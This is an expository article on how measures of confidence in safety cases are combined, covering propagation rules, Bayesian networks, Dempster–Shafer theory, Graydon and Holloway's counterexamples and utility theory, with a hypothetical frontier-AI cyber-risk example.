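# Utility functions for combining measures of confidence in safety arguments, and how reproducible their results are

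## Safety cases and the different measures of confidence in them

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use in a given setting. The broader term, assurance case, also covers arguments about security and other critical properties. Safety cases developed in energy, petrochemicals and transport, where assurance had mostly meant following design rules. After the accidents of the 1960s to 1980s, critics objected that rules gave companies little reason to think through the dangers of their own systems, as Buhl, Sett and colleagues recount in *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024). A safety case instead puts the burden of proof on the developer, because reviewers presume that the system is unsafe until they are given a convincing argument that it is safe. The developer writes the case, a reviewer inside or outside the company examines it, and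 a board or regulator then makes a "go/no go" decision.

Reviewers of a safety case usually reach more than one judgement. They may find no fault in its logic and think its main claim very probable, yet still have objections that nobody has answered. A utility function, which gives each outcome a number so that people can compare options, is one way to combine these findings into a single judgement that anyone could recompute. Writers on safety cases have suggested using utility functions this way more often than they have done so.

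### A short example

*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) uses hypothetical details to work through part of a safety case for a frontier AI system, one of the most capable general-purpose models. The paper follows Assurance 2.0, a method for building and judging safety cases that Bloomfield and Rushby describe in *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* (2024).

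The top claim is that deploying the system poses no unacceptable cyber risk. One branch below it deals with new types of attack. Nobody can test a model for attacks that nobody has thought of yet, so the developer promises to notice them and react. The claim on this branch is that it takes at most seven days to detect a new type of attack and take the AI offline. Three subclaims support it:

- monitoring detects every new type of attack within one day;
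- the developer updates the safety case within five days of detection;
- the developer takes the system offline within one day of the top claim becoming false.

The three steps take one, five and one days, which add up to seven only if each step starts as soon as the previous one ends. This condition is the side-claim. Without it, the three subclaims could all be true even if the whole process took two weeks.

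The lowest level of the argument is evidence. For the last subclaim, the evidence is a successful test of the emergency shutdown protocol, which comes with a side-claim that the test resembled real conditions. The argument also has two defeaters, which are specific reasons for doubt. One concerns the evidence for detection, because attackers sometimes exploit a weakness for a long time before anyone notices. The other is evidence that the company would not follow its shutdown protocol under pressure, when switching off a commercial product is expensive.

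The fragment belongs to an *inability* argument, in which the developer tries to show that the system could not cause serious harm in any realistic setting. *Safety Cases* (2024), by Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, describes three other kinds of argument: *control* (safeguards would stop the system from causing harm), *trustworthiness* (the system could cause harm but reliably behaves as intended) and *deference* (credible AI advisers judge the system safe). Clymer and colleagues expect developers to move through the four in that order as systems grow more powerful.

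### Confidence and the probability inside a claim

Confidence is an assessor's degree of belief that a claim is true. In *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) express it as a subjective probability, so an assessor with 95% confidence in a claim has 5% doubt.

Many safety claims contain a probability, which is easy to confuse with an assessor's confidence in the claim. A developer might claim that a protection system fails on fewer than one demand in a million. Buhl and colleagues give an example objective for frontier AI in which risk becomes unacceptable when the yearly probability of an event that kills at least 1,000 people reaches one in ten million. An assessor can be 95% or only 60% confident that a system meets such a threshold, and the threshold is the same either way. Barrett and colleagues compare this to weather forecasting. If a forecaster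 predicts sun for tomorrow and records show that such forecasts fail one time in twenty, the resulting 95% confidence describes how well the forecasting works. It would apply just as well to a forecast that was itself a probability.

Civil aircraft are an example of both numbers. Regulators want catastrophic failures to be rarer than about one in a billion flying hours. Testing alone cannot establish this. Bloomfield and Rushby explain that, without other information, *n* hours without a failure give only about a 50% chance of another *n* hours without one, so the test would have to run for about 115,000 years. But if the way engineers designed and checked the software gives assessors good reason to be 95% confident that it contains no critical fault, the same *n* failure-free hours make another 10*n* hours free of critical failure likely. Unlike the one-in-a-billion failure rate, the 95%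 is a measure of confidence that no critical fault exists. The remaining 5% of doubt is not a failure rate either, since a fault may be present but rarely cause a failure.

A confidence figure therefore means little without the claim it applies to. A developer can make a strong claim ("no cyber risk") with low confidence, or a weaker one ("the chance of losses above X billion is at most Y") with higher confidence. Two safety cases with 95% confidence may support very different claims.

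SCSC's *Assurance Case Guidance* (2021), from a British professional network for safety-critical systems, recommends separating the risk argument from the confidence argument. In its example of an insulin pump, the risk argument covers the hazards to the patient and how the design deals with each. The confidence argument covers whether to believe the risk argument, including whether the design document matches the pump the patient uses. Configuration records and the absence of reports of patients tampering with their pumps are relevant evidence. Although this evidence doesn't make the pump safer, it gives an assessor better grounds for believing that it is safe.

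### What an assessor can measure

*Soundness* is the simplest of the measures. An argument is valid if its conclusion must be true whenever its premises are, and sound if its premises are also true. In Assurance 2.0, checking validity means checking that the argument is connected, has one top claim, and ends in evidence or declared assumptions. To judge soundness, assessors must agree that each step holds and that each item of evidence is weighty enough. The yes-or-no verdict therefore depends on a threshold, and Barrett and colleagues observe that the method leaves practitioners to set it. The verdict is also coarse. If a developer tests the software less thoroughly and lowers the threshold to match, the case remains sound, although it now deserves less confidence.

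*Weight of evidence* is a measure of how much a piece of evidence contributes. An assessor may be very sure of a claim after seeing a test report simply because he was very sure before. To separate the two, Assurance 2.0 borrows a formula from I. J. Good, who developed it with Alan Turing in wartime codebreaking:

log [ P(E|C) / P(E|not C) ]

Here P(E|C) is the probability of seeing evidence E if claim C is true, and P(E|not C) is the probability of seeing it if C is false. Evidence that is equally likely whether C is true or false scores zero, and evidence against the claim scores below zero.

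In an example from Bloomfield and Rushby's 2025 report, the evidence is that a program passes its tests. A correct program passes with probability 98.53%, an incorrect one with probability 33.07%. The ratio is 2.98, and its logarithm to base 10 is 0.47. A pass therefore roughly triples the odds that the program is correct, which would raise an undecided assessor's confidence from 50% to 75%. The assessor in the example starts at about 98.5%, however, and ends at 99.49%, even though a third of faulty programs would pass the same tests.

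In a second version of the example, the assessors insist on a specification suited to testing before any testing starts. A correct program then passes with probability 99.45% and an incorrect one with probability 13.33%, so the ratio rises to about 7.5 and its logarithm to 0.87. The probability that a program is correct once it has passed rises only slightly, to 99.85%. An assessor who looked only at that figure would hardly notice that the tests had become much better at catching faulty programs. Bloomfield and Rushby admit that they made up the inputs, so the example shows how the two measures behave but provides no evidence about real testing.

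Good's formula is one of several such measures, and the choice among them can matter. Keynes's measure is log[P(C|E)/P(C)], the logarithm of the factor by which the evidence multiplies the claim's probability. Evidence that lifts a claim from 10% to 30% scores higher on Keynes's measure than evidence that lifts another from 50% to 90% (0.48 against 0.26), but lower on Good's (0.59 against 0.95). Bloomfield and Rushby accept that such measures can rank evidence differently, but expect them to agree where the evidence is strong, as it needs to be for assurance.

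When most people ask how confident an assessor is, they mean the *probability of the top claim*. Assessors estimate P(C|E) for the claims that rest directly on evidence (Barrett and colleagues assume 0.6 for detection, 0.9 for revision and 0.8 for removal), and a propagation rule uses these estimates to calculate probabilities for the claims above them. The value of the result is disputed. In their 2024 paper, Bloomfield and Rushby put little weight on the absolute values and wanted the numbers mainly for comparing arguments. Practitioners are even more skeptical. In one set of interviews that Barrett and colleagues cite, 13 of 19 had a negative view of quantitative methods and one had a positive view.

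The *state of the defeaters* can be a simple tally. Goodenough and colleagues proposed writing it as x|y, for x doubts resolved out of y raised, and called it a Baconian probability, after Francis Bacon. It is not an ordinary probability, and *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) notes that nobody has defined how much confidence should rise with each resolved doubt. The proportion of doubts resolved can also fall when a review is more thorough. A reviewer who has resolved three doubts out of three, then finds five more and resolves four of them, goes from 3|3 to 7|8, though the case has probably improved.

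Assurance 2.0 instead uses the status of each defeater, which assessors may refute, sustain, leave uninvestigated or accept as a residual doubt. A single sustained or uninvestigated defeater leaves the claim it targets unsupported, along with every claim above it, up to the top claim. The seven-day fragment has two open defeaters, so it fails for now, whatever probabilities anyone assigns to its parts. Barrett and colleagues leave open whether refuting a defeater should only restore an assessor's earlier confidence or raise it above that level.

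*Residual risk* is the risk that remains after assessors have examined a doubt and accepted it. They multiply its likelihood by its severity, or classify it as significant, minor, manageable or negligible. Significant risks cannot stay in the case, but minor ones can if there are few enough of them. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of code-analysis warnings that a person has to check by hand. Ten might be acceptable, but a hundred might not be.

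When the probability of a failure and the harm it would cause can both be estimated, multiplying them gives the residual risk in money or lives. Suppose monitoring misses its one-day limit for one attack in a hundred, and each late detection costs $2 billion. The residual risk is then $20 million per attack. In this case, as Barrett and colleagues recognise, such figures would be little better than guesses. The developer relies on monitoring because nobody can foresee the attacks, so nobody can say how likely a missed one would be or how much harm it would do.

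The last measure is *agreement among reviewers*, for instance the spread of their estimates. Barrett and colleagues built a panel of 50 simulated experts, all instances of one language model playing different roles, and polled it for up to five rounds, stopping early if the standard deviation of the estimates fell below ten percentage points. A narrow spread is reassuring only if the panellists would not all make the same mistake, and instances of one model might well all make it. In a trial on 100 forecasting questions, the panel tended to be wrong more often where its members disagreed more, but the result just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.053).

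| Measure | Scale | Arithmetic that makes sense |
|---|---|---|
| Soundness | Binary: yes or no | One bad step makes the whole case unsound |
| Weight of evidence | Logarithm of a ratio; zero for irrelevant evidence, no upper limit | Weights add if the items of evidence are independent, both when the claim is true and when it is false |
| Probability of the top claim | Probability, from 0 to 1 | The laws of probability |
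| State of the defeaters | A count (x out of y), or a status for each defeater | Counts compare fairly only over the same list of doubts |
| Residual risk | Ordinal classes, or expected money or lives | Expected losses in one unit add; classes only rank |
| Agreement among reviewers | Spread, in percentage points | Spreads compare between panels that answered the same question |

### Why the measures do not add up

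Adding up all six measures on a scorecard can produce a ranking that depends on the units used. Suppose the assessors in case A have 95% confidence in the top claim and expect a residual loss of $20 million, while those in case B have 90% confidence and expect a loss of $5 million. If each case is scored as confidence minus loss, with the loss in millions, A gets 0.95 − 20 = −19.05 and B gets 0.90 − 5 = −4.10, so B scores higher. With the loss in billions, A gets 0.930 and B gets 0.895, so A scores higher, although neither system has changed. Whoever picks the unit accidentally sets an exchange rate between confidence and dollars.

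Ordinal grades have the same problem. Numbering the four classes of residual risk from 1 to 4 implies that the steps between them are equal, which nobody has claimed. If soundness enters the sum as a one or a zero, a high enough probability can make up for an unsound argument. In Assurance 2.0, by contrast, assessors calculate the probability only after they have found the case sound. The measures also overlap. An open defeater counts against both the tally and soundness, and it will probably lower the assessor's probability too, so a plain sum could count one doubt three times.

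### Three kinds of combining

"Combining confidence" can refer to any of three tasks. One is combining confidence in the subclaims within a single argument. Detection, revision and removal must all succeed for the seven-day claim to hold, so confidence in that claim cannot be higher than confidence in the weakest of these subclaims. Each further necessary subclaim adds another way for the claim to fail.

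A safety case sometimes gives several arguments for one claim. In an example from Bloomfield and Rushby's 2025 report, a developer wants to show that a program contains no unreachable code, and offers both testing and static analysis, which examines code without running it. Each method removes some doubts that the other leaves, so together they should make an assessor more confident than either would alone, as long as they do not miss the same problems.

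Both of those tasks begin and end with probabilities, so probability theory applies to them, even if people dispute which rule fits which argument. But it does not determine how to combine unlike measures of the same case. For example, no law of probability fixes how many dollars of residual risk a percentage point of confidence is worth, or whether a split panel should hold back a case that is otherwise in order. The answers depend on what the people deciding care about, and how much.

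An evaluator can keep the measures separate, and Bloomfield and Rushby (2022), in *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0*, hold that confidence "cannot be reduced to a single attribute or measurement". But they also want every evaluation to end in a written statement that includes a decision on deployment. The evaluator may have a sound argument, 90% confidence in the top claim, one accepted doubt, $5 million of expected loss and a panel that cannot agree, and must still decide whether the system should go into use.

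## Rules for combining probabilities within and across arguments

An assessor who has assigned probabilities to the evidence in a safety case still needs a way to derive a probability for the top claim. The simplest propagation rules take one line of arithmetic, and the seven-day claim in the cyber-misuse case is small enough to work through by hand.

### The product rule and the sum of doubts

Suppose a claim C follows from premises S1 to Sn, counting any side-claim as a premise. Whenever all the premises are true, C is true too, so an assessor should be at least as confident in C as in the premises taken together:

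P(C) ≥ P(S1 and S2 and … and Sn)

The two sides are equal if C could not be true in any other way. The remaining step is to estimate the right-hand side from the confidence in each premise.

For two premises, the laws of probability give P(S1 and S2) = P(S1) × P(S2|S1). If the premises are independent, learning that one is true does not change the probability of the other, and P(S2|S1) is simply P(S2). Repeating this step for every premise gives the *product rule*:

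P(S1 and … and Sn) = P(S1) × P(S2) × … × P(Sn)

The *sum-of-doubts rule* starts from the ways in which the argument can fail. It fails if at least one premise is false, and the probability that at least one of several things happens is never more than the sum of their probabilities. Doubt in C is therefore at most the sum of the doubts in the premises:

P(C) ≥ 1 − [(1 − P(S1)) + (1 − P(S2)) + … + (1 − P(Sn))]

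If the right-hand side is negative, the bound is zero. This is the Fréchet lower bound. Barrett and colleagues wrongly list independence among its assumptions; the bound holds however the premises depend on one another. It is exact when no two premises can be false at once, which is not generally true of independent premises.

### The seven-day claim

Barrett and colleagues apply both rules to this claim. Each of its three subclaims has an assumed confidence from its evidence and a side-claim about that evidence.

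| Subclaim | Confidence given the evidence | Confidence in the side-claim | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection within one day | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.48 |
| Safety case updated within five days | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.81 |
| System offline within one day | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.56 |

The seventh element is the side-claim that there are no delays between the steps, with a confidence of 0.8. The product rule gives 0.48 × 0.81 × 0.56 × 0.8, or about 0.17. Although every input is at least 0.6, the assessor judges the claim much more likely to be false than true.

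The seven doubts are 0.4, 0.2, 0.1, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.2, which add up to 1.5. Since this is more than 1, the sum-of-doubts rule gives a confidence of 0. This is the lowest value consistent with the seven figures, so it does not mean the claim is false. Without information about dependence, confidence that every element holds could be anywhere between 0 and 0.6. It is 0 if some element always fails, and 0.6, the same as for the weakest element, if the doubts all overlap.

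Barrett and colleagues also work backwards from a target of 95% confidence in the seven-day claim. If confidence is equal across all seven elements, the product rule requires 99.27% in each (the seventh root of 0.95) and the sum of doubts requires 99.29% (5% of doubt split seven ways). The rules nearly agree here because small doubts seldom coincide. Barrett and colleagues think 99.3% would be very hard to reach for claims about future attacks and about how a company behaves under pressure.

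The fragment is also only a small part of a safety case. In *A Scalability Analysis of Quantitative Confidence Assessment Methods for Assurance Cases*, Diemert and Weber (2026) found that six published cases had an average of 110 items of evidence each. With 99% confidence in each of 110 necessary items, the product rule gives 33% and the sum of doubts gives zero. To reach 95% by the product rule, an assessor would need more than 99.95% confidence in every item.

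### Why Bloomfield and Rushby changed their method

Bloomfield and Rushby proposed both rules for Assurance 2.0, but by December 2025 they no longer recommended them for general use. Calculated confidence falls at every level of the argument, so it is always very low for the top claim. The results also depend very little on how the argument works. A developer who replaces one broad claim at 95% confidence with five narrow ones at 97% each has probably learned something about the system, but the product rule lowers the calculated confidence to 86%. Bloomfield and Rushby's earlier remedy was to let assessors adjust the result by hand.

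Their explanation is that subclaims combine differently in logic and in probability. A logical check requires every subclaim to be true, whatever its purpose. But how confidence in the subclaims should combine depends on whether they deal with different hazards, address the same doubt in different ways, or describe successive steps of a process.

The new method treats doubt about a claim as a space of concerns, which are scenarios in which the claim is false. Each subclaim eliminates some of these concerns, and confidence in the subclaim is the share of the space it eliminates. The rule for combining subclaims depends on how the eliminated regions overlap.

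*Diverse* subclaims eliminate concerns by different means. In the unreachable-code example, an assessor might have 95% confidence from testing and 90% from static analysis. If the methods are independent, a concern survives only if both miss it, so the doubts multiply:

doubt(parent) = doubt(S1) × doubt(S2) × … × doubt(Sn)

Here 5% × 10% leaves 0.5% doubt, or 99.5% confidence. Bloomfield and Rushby then multiply by confidence in the side-claim that the methods are diverse. If that confidence is 90%, the result is 89.55%, lower than the 95% from testing alone. The multiplication gives the whole argument no weight if the methods are not diverse, even though the testing would still be evidence.

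*Partitioned* subclaims each cover a separate part of the space. With two hazards, the parts might be hazard 1 alone, hazard 2 alone, and everything else, including both together. Confidence in the parent is a weighted average, where each weight w is that part's share of the total concern:

conf(parent) = w1 × conf(S1) + w2 × conf(S2) + … + wn × conf(Sn)

With weights of 60%, 30% and 10% and confidence of 90%, 95% and 80%, the average is 90.5%.

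*Contained* subclaims are nested, so the strongest one already eliminates everything the others do, and confidence in the parent is the highest of the individual values. If testing gives 95% and static analysis finds only problems that testing would also have found, confidence in the parent stays at 95%. Bloomfield and Rushby see little use for such arguments, but the formula gives a cautious figure for diverse subclaims when nobody can show that they are independent.

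*Cumulative* subclaims build on one another, and all of them must hold. The chain rule of probability applies:

conf(parent) = P(S1) × P(S2|S1) × P(S3|S1 and S2) × …

If the first subclaim has 90% confidence, the second has 89% given the first, and the third has 95% given both, the combined confidence is 76%.

Bloomfield and Rushby also run one set of inputs through all their formulas. Three subclaims have confidence of 0.9, 0.85 and 0.8.

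| Rule | Relation between the subclaims | Confidence in the parent |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of doubts | All necessary, dependence unknown | at least 0.55 |
| Product | All necessary and independent | 0.612 |
| Cumulative | All necessary, later ones conditional on earlier ones (0.89 and 0.95) | 0.761 |
| Partitioned | Separate parts, weighted 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 | 0.865 |
| Contained | Nested | 0.9 |
| Diverse | Independent ways of removing the same doubt | 0.997 |

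Reclassifying these subclaims from contained to diverse cuts the doubt from 10% to 0.3% without any new evidence. The result therefore depends at least as much on how assessors classify the step as on the probabilities they enter.

The new method barely improves confidence in the seven-day claim. Detection, updating and removal follow one another, so Bloomfield and Rushby classify them as cumulative. They point out that the subclaims are already conditional, since the five days for updating the safety case only start once someone has detected an attack. On this reading, the product of the subclaims' probabilities is exact. It comes to 21.8%, and including the side-claim about delays brings it back down to 17%.

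However, the wording of a subclaim does not show what an assessor had in mind when estimating it. Barrett and colleagues note that the same team and budget may serve all three steps. If so, learning that detection had worked would be a reason to think the other two steps more likely to succeed. An assessor who did not account for this would have given estimates too low for the chain rule.

### Several arguments for one claim

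Suppose a developer offers two arguments, or legs, either of which would be enough to establish the claim. An assessor has 0.9 confidence in one and 0.8 in the other, so the doubts are 0.1 and 0.2. The claim loses its support only if both legs fail. If they fail independently, the probability of both failing is 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02, which leaves confidence of 0.98.

Without independence, probability theory guarantees only 0.9, the confidence in the stronger leg. This is the right figure if everything that would make the stronger leg fail would also make the weaker one fail, for instance because both rely on the same faulty specification. If the weaker leg fails half the time when the stronger one does, the probability that both fail is 0.05 and confidence is 0.95. Assuming independence cuts the doubt from 10% to 2%, and the assumption matters more when the legs are weak. In Bloomfield and Rushby's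 example, two subclaims at 49% each give 74% under independence, but the true figure could be anything from 49% to 98%.

Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *The use of multilegged arguments to increase confidence in safety claims*, studied how much a second leg adds to confidence. They modelled a claim about how often an idealised safety system fails when called on, supported by one leg based on testing and another based on verification. They worked through the model algebraically to see how the result depended on the assumptions. In one fairly plausible example, the second leg reduced doubt to a third of its previous level. But in other cases, an entirely favourable second leg left the assessor less confident. They took no position on whether this happens when experts judge real systems.

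A second argument leg can lower confidence in a claim even when its evidence is favourable, as this invented example shows. Suppose an assessor is 90% sure of a claim after the first leg, and the claim can only be false if the specification is wrong. The second leg is a set of tests whose oracle, the standard for judging the program's output, comes from the same specification. If the specification is right, the oracle is strict and raises a false alarm one time in five, so the program passes with probability 80%. If the specification is wrong, the oracle accepts nearly everything, and the program passes with probability 90%. A pass is therefore slightly more likely if the claim is false, and it lowers the assessor's confidence from 90% to 88.9%.

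This is consistent with the guaranteed minimum of 0.9 above, which is the lowest possible probability that at least one leg is good when confidence in each leg is held fixed. In a case like Littlewood and Wright's, the result of the second leg can change what the assessor thinks of an assumption behind the first.

### Bayesian networks

Assessors can represent shared assumptions like this one with a Bayesian network, a diagram in which each node is an uncertain quantity and each arrow marks a dependence. The assessor supplies a table of conditional probabilities for each node, and software computes the other probabilities. A network can model a particular pattern of dependence, whereas the formulas above assume either independence or a worst case. It can also compute probabilities in either direction, such as how likely an incorrect program is to pass its tests, or how likely a program is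 to be correct if it fails them.

The testing example in the previous section comes from such a network. Bloomfield and Rushby assume a 99% chance that the specification is correct. If it is, the program has a 99% chance of being correct and the oracle about a 98% chance. If it is not, those chances drop to 50% and about 1%. A correct oracle passes an incorrect program 5% of the time, and an incorrect oracle does so 30% of the time.

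With these inputs, the network gives an incorrect program a 13.7% chance of passing, whereas the report gives 33.07%. The calculation matches the published figure if a bad oracle passes an incorrect program about 86% of the time instead of 30%. Readers can find this discrepancy only because the report printed its tables. A pass multiplies the odds that the program is correct by about seven with the printed inputs, compared with about three using the published figure. Bloomfield and Rushby's advice to insist on a testable specification still holds, since with the printed inputs it cuts the chance of an incorrect program passing from 13.7% to 7.6%.

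Nobody can derive a useful network mechanically from a safety argument, because a person has to add the fact, missing from the argument, that a bad specification damages both the program and the oracle. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore suggest using networks only for steps whose subclaims depend on one another in complicated ways, and the simpler formulas elsewhere.

### Dempster–Shafer theory and subjective logic

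A probability of 50% can mean that strong evidence points both ways or that there is no evidence at all. Dempster–Shafer theory, a generalisation of probability theory, distinguishes these cases by letting an assessor leave some belief uncommitted. Guiochet, Do Hoang and Kaaniche (2015), in *A Model for Safety Case Confidence Assessment*, illustrate this with an indicator light. An observer might assign 0.2 of her belief to the light being on and 0.5 to its being off, and leave 0.3 uncommitted. The plausibility that the light is on is one minus her belief that it is off, or 0.5. The gap between this plausibility and her belief of 0.2 that the light is on represents her ignorance.

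Guiochet and colleagues' method for safety cases assumes that the items of evidence cannot be false, so whatever is not belief is ignorance. For two alternative arguments with confidence of 0.5 and 0.75, the method gives 0.875 when each argument would fully establish the claim. Subtracting the product of the doubts from 1 gives the same number (1 − 0.5 × 0.25). Dempster–Shafer theory matters more when assessors also record disbelief and have to combine sources that conflict. Dempster's original rule for combining sources assumes they are independent. Critics have questioned its results, and researchers have proposed many alternatives, which Bloomfield and Rushby take as a sign that the details remain unsettled.

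Subjective logic builds on similar ideas. An opinion about a claim consists of belief, disbelief and uncertainty, which add up to one, together with a base rate, the probability that the assessor would assign without any evidence. Assessors can derive the first three from counts. With *r* favourable observations, *s* unfavourable ones and a constant that is usually 2, they are:

- belief = r / (r + s + 2)
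- disbelief = s / (r + s + 2)
- uncertainty = 2 / (r + s + 2)

One observation for a claim and one against it give a belief of 0.25, a disbelief of 0.25 and an uncertainty of 0.5. Forty-nine observations on each side give 0.49, 0.49 and 0.02. With a base rate of one half, both opinions correspond to a probability of 50%, but the second rests on far more evidence.

Earlier work applied subjective logic to parts of safety arguments. *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments* (Herd, Kelly and colleagues, 2026) extends it to whole arguments. Its semantics is compositional, meaning that the opinion on any claim follows from the opinions directly below it and the type of link between them. It uses one operation for subclaims that must all hold, another for alternatives, and a third for merging separate evidence about the same claim. To account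 for doubt about the inferences themselves, the assessor states for every link how strongly the conclusion would hold if the premise were true and how strongly if it were false.

In their worked example, each inference carries belief of 0.95 and uncertainty of 0.05 when its premise is true. Even with complete confidence in all three items of evidence, the top claim has belief of only 0.86, and the remaining 0.14 is uncertainty from the inferences. With weaker evidence, the result is 0.74 belief, 0.05 disbelief and 0.21 uncertainty. Doubt still accumulates between the evidence and the top claim, as it does under the product rule, but the result separates ignorance from evidence against the claim. One goal in the example has no evidence, but this leaves the result unchanged because the goal is a second source of support for a claim that already has one.

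Herd and colleagues warn that several of their operations assume independent evidence, and that developers often break this assumption by computing multiple metrics on the same dataset. Littlewood and Wright studied the same problem, and using a more expressive format does not remove it.

Diemert and Weber estimated how many decisions an assessor must make for an argument with about 350 nodes. One Bayesian-network method needs up to 971 decisions. One Dempster–Shafer method needs up to 1,716, partly because the assessor must make two judgements about each item of evidence instead of one. If software supplies sensible defaults for four steps in five, the totals fall to 480 and 735, or about 14 and 26 hours of work. These times are rough because Diemert and Weber assumed five minutes for each judgement about evidence and half a minute for every other decision, and did not time anyone.

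### Graydon and Holloway's counterexamples

A propagation rule can be mathematically correct and still be a poor guide to judging a safety case. In *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* (2016), NASA researchers Graydon and Holloway looked for such failures in twelve techniques. Five used Bayesian networks, six used Dempster–Shafer theory or related methods, and one used weighted averages. For each technique, they tried to reproduce the inventors' published example, then changed the example to see whether the answer stayed plausible. They kept the inventors' weights and settings where they could, so that nobody could blame the result on misuse.

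They found counterexamples to nine of the twelve. They could not test the other three, because two lacked a reproducible worked example and the third's example was unsuitable for variation.

One counterexample concerns a Dempster–Shafer method by Ayoub and colleagues. The argument covers 21 hazards. The evidence for all of them was reasonably good at first, and the method rated the support for the safety claim at 0.801. Graydon and Holloway then made the evidence for one hazard very bad, lowering its rating from 0.8 to 0.05. Because the other 20 hazards masked the bad one, the overall rating fell only to 0.765, and the method still counted the argument as acceptable.

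Next they merged 19 of the well-supported hazards into one. The system and the evidence were the same, but the rating dropped to 0.079 and the argument became unacceptable. The result therefore depended on how finely analysts divide up hazards, which is largely a matter of convenience.

Another counterexample concerns a Bayesian-network method by Zhao and colleagues. Their example is an argument that a system is safe because the developer has eliminated every hazard on a list, so it depends heavily on the list being complete. With 85% confidence that the list is complete, the method gives 89.5% confidence in safety. Raising the 85% to 99.9% gives 90.0%. Lowering it to 0.1%, which means being almost sure that the list has gaps, still gives 86.4%.

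Bloomfield and Rushby reply that neither problem affects their new method. They say the case in the masking example would fail the soundness check, which comes before any averaging, because nobody would accept a subclaim with such bad evidence as true. For the hazard list, they multiply confidence that the listed hazards are gone by confidence in the side-claim that the list is complete. If the first is 90%, then 85% confidence in the list gives 76.5%, and 99.9% gives 89.9%. By the same rule, 0.1% would give 0.09%.

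The reply about the hazard list is convincing, but the reply about masking works only for subclaims weak enough to fail the soundness check. Suppose assessors accept any subclaim with at least 80% confidence, and a case has 21 equally weighted hazards, 20 at 99% confidence and one at 80%. The case is sound, and its average of 98.1% doesn't reveal the weak subclaim. Bloomfield and Rushby expect assessors to look at the figures for individual subclaims, where the 80% would stand out, but an assessor who passes on only the average would hide it.

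Graydon and Holloway's point about dividing up hazards also applies to simple averages. Two subclaims at 95% and 50% average 72.5%, but if an analyst splits the first into ten smaller ones, still at 95% each, the average rises to 90.9%. Bloomfield and Rushby call this example contrived, because a partition should follow natural divisions and confidence in the smaller claims would change. Their weighted formula is a simpler defence. If the original subclaim covered half of the concerns, its ten parts should share that half, which keeps the weighted average at 72.5%, although assessors then have to defend the weights.

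Graydon and Holloway's main complaint was that the inventors of these techniques mostly offered worked examples, when only experiments or historical studies could show that the results deserve trust. One technique had an experiment with 31 students, and another had a survey of 21 safety experts. In their 2025 report, Bloomfield and Rushby answer the counterexamples, but they also rely on worked examples with assumed numbers.

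### Belief and importance

Graydon and Holloway also noticed that few of the papers explain how to use the result. If a method gives 80% confidence, the reader cannot tell whether that is enough to put the system into service. Nešić and colleagues (2021) describe a common approach, which is to accept a claim once the calculated belief exceeds a preset threshold. But the rules do not include a way to set this threshold, and the same inputs give the same confidence however severe the consequences of a failure would be.

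They also do not determine how much each part of the case matters. Barrett and colleagues suggest that detection may be more important than the other steps of the seven-day claim, because an early warning gives the company time to plan other responses. This is a reason to care more about detection, but it does not change the probability that the seven-day claim is true, so it should be left out of the calculation.

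The weights in a partitioned argument can easily mix probabilities with value judgements. Bloomfield and Rushby describe them as shares of the concerns or risks, and elsewhere as reflecting a part's "importance or risk". If the weights are probabilities, the weighted average is a probability too. In the example with weights of 60%, 30% and 10%, it was 90.5%. Now suppose an assessor doubles the last weight because accidents in that part would kill more people, and rescales the weights to add up to 100%. The result falls to 89.5%, although her confidence in each subclaim has not changed. The new figure is no longer her confidence in the parent claim, because it also reflects a value judgement about how much worse some accidents are than others.

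## What a utility function is and where confidence enters it

How much confidence is enough depends on how bad a failure would be and how much people gain from using the system. Utility theory can account for both. A utility function assigns each outcome a number, called its utility. For each option, a decision-maker multiplies the utility of each possible outcome by that outcome's probability and adds up the results. The total is the option's expected utility, and she chooses the option with the highest one.

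### The axioms and the theorem

In 1947, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that anyone whose preferences meet four conditions chooses as if maximising the expected value of such a function. The conditions concern gambles, which are lists of outcomes with a probability for each. Demski, on the Alignment Forum, a website for research on AI safety, gives them in their modern form:

- *Completeness*: given any two gambles, the person prefers one of them or is indifferent.
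- *Transitivity*: if she prefers A to B and B to C, she prefers A to C.
- *Continuity*: if she prefers A to B and B to C, there is some probability that makes B exactly as good as a gamble between A and C.
- *Independence*: if she prefers A to B, she also prefers a gamble between A and C to the same gamble with B in place of A.

Completeness is a strong assumption. Von Neumann and Morgenstern conceded that a person might be neither able to rank two options nor indifferent between them, and they wondered how often this happens in organisations.

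Continuity also provides a way to measure utility, which Abbas (2010) explains in *Constructing Multiattribute Utility Functions for Decision Analysis*. The analyst gives the best outcome a utility of 1 and the worst a utility of 0. For any outcome in between, she asks what chance of getting the best outcome, and otherwise the worst, would be exactly as good as having the intermediate outcome for certain, and she uses that chance as the intermediate outcome's utility.

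Suppose a company's board is deciding whether to deploy a system. The best outcome is deployment without an accident (utility 1), the worst is deployment with one (utility 0), and holding the system back is in between. If the board would find deploying and holding back equally attractive when the chance of avoiding an accident is 99.9%, then holding back has a utility of 0.999. The expected utility of deployment is the chance of avoiding an accident, so the board should deploy if that chance is 99.95% and hold back if it is 99.8%.

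The choice of 0 and 1 for the two ends is arbitrary. Multiplying every utility by the same positive number, or adding the same constant to each, preserves the order of the options, just as converting from Celsius to Fahrenheit preserves the order of temperatures. Calling an outcome with a utility of 0.8 twice as good as one with 0.4 is therefore meaningless. Ratios of differences are meaningful, however. In the board's case, the step from an accident to holding back is 999 times as large as the step from holding back to a successful deployment, whatever the scale. The theorem also provides no basis for comparing different people's utilities, so one regulator's 0.9 need not equal another's.

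### Probabilities, value functions and scores

The board's 0.999 came from a question about probabilities, but it is a utility, so it represents what the board wants rather than how likely it believes an accident to be. A board with the same beliefs but a greater dread of accidents might have answered 0.9999.

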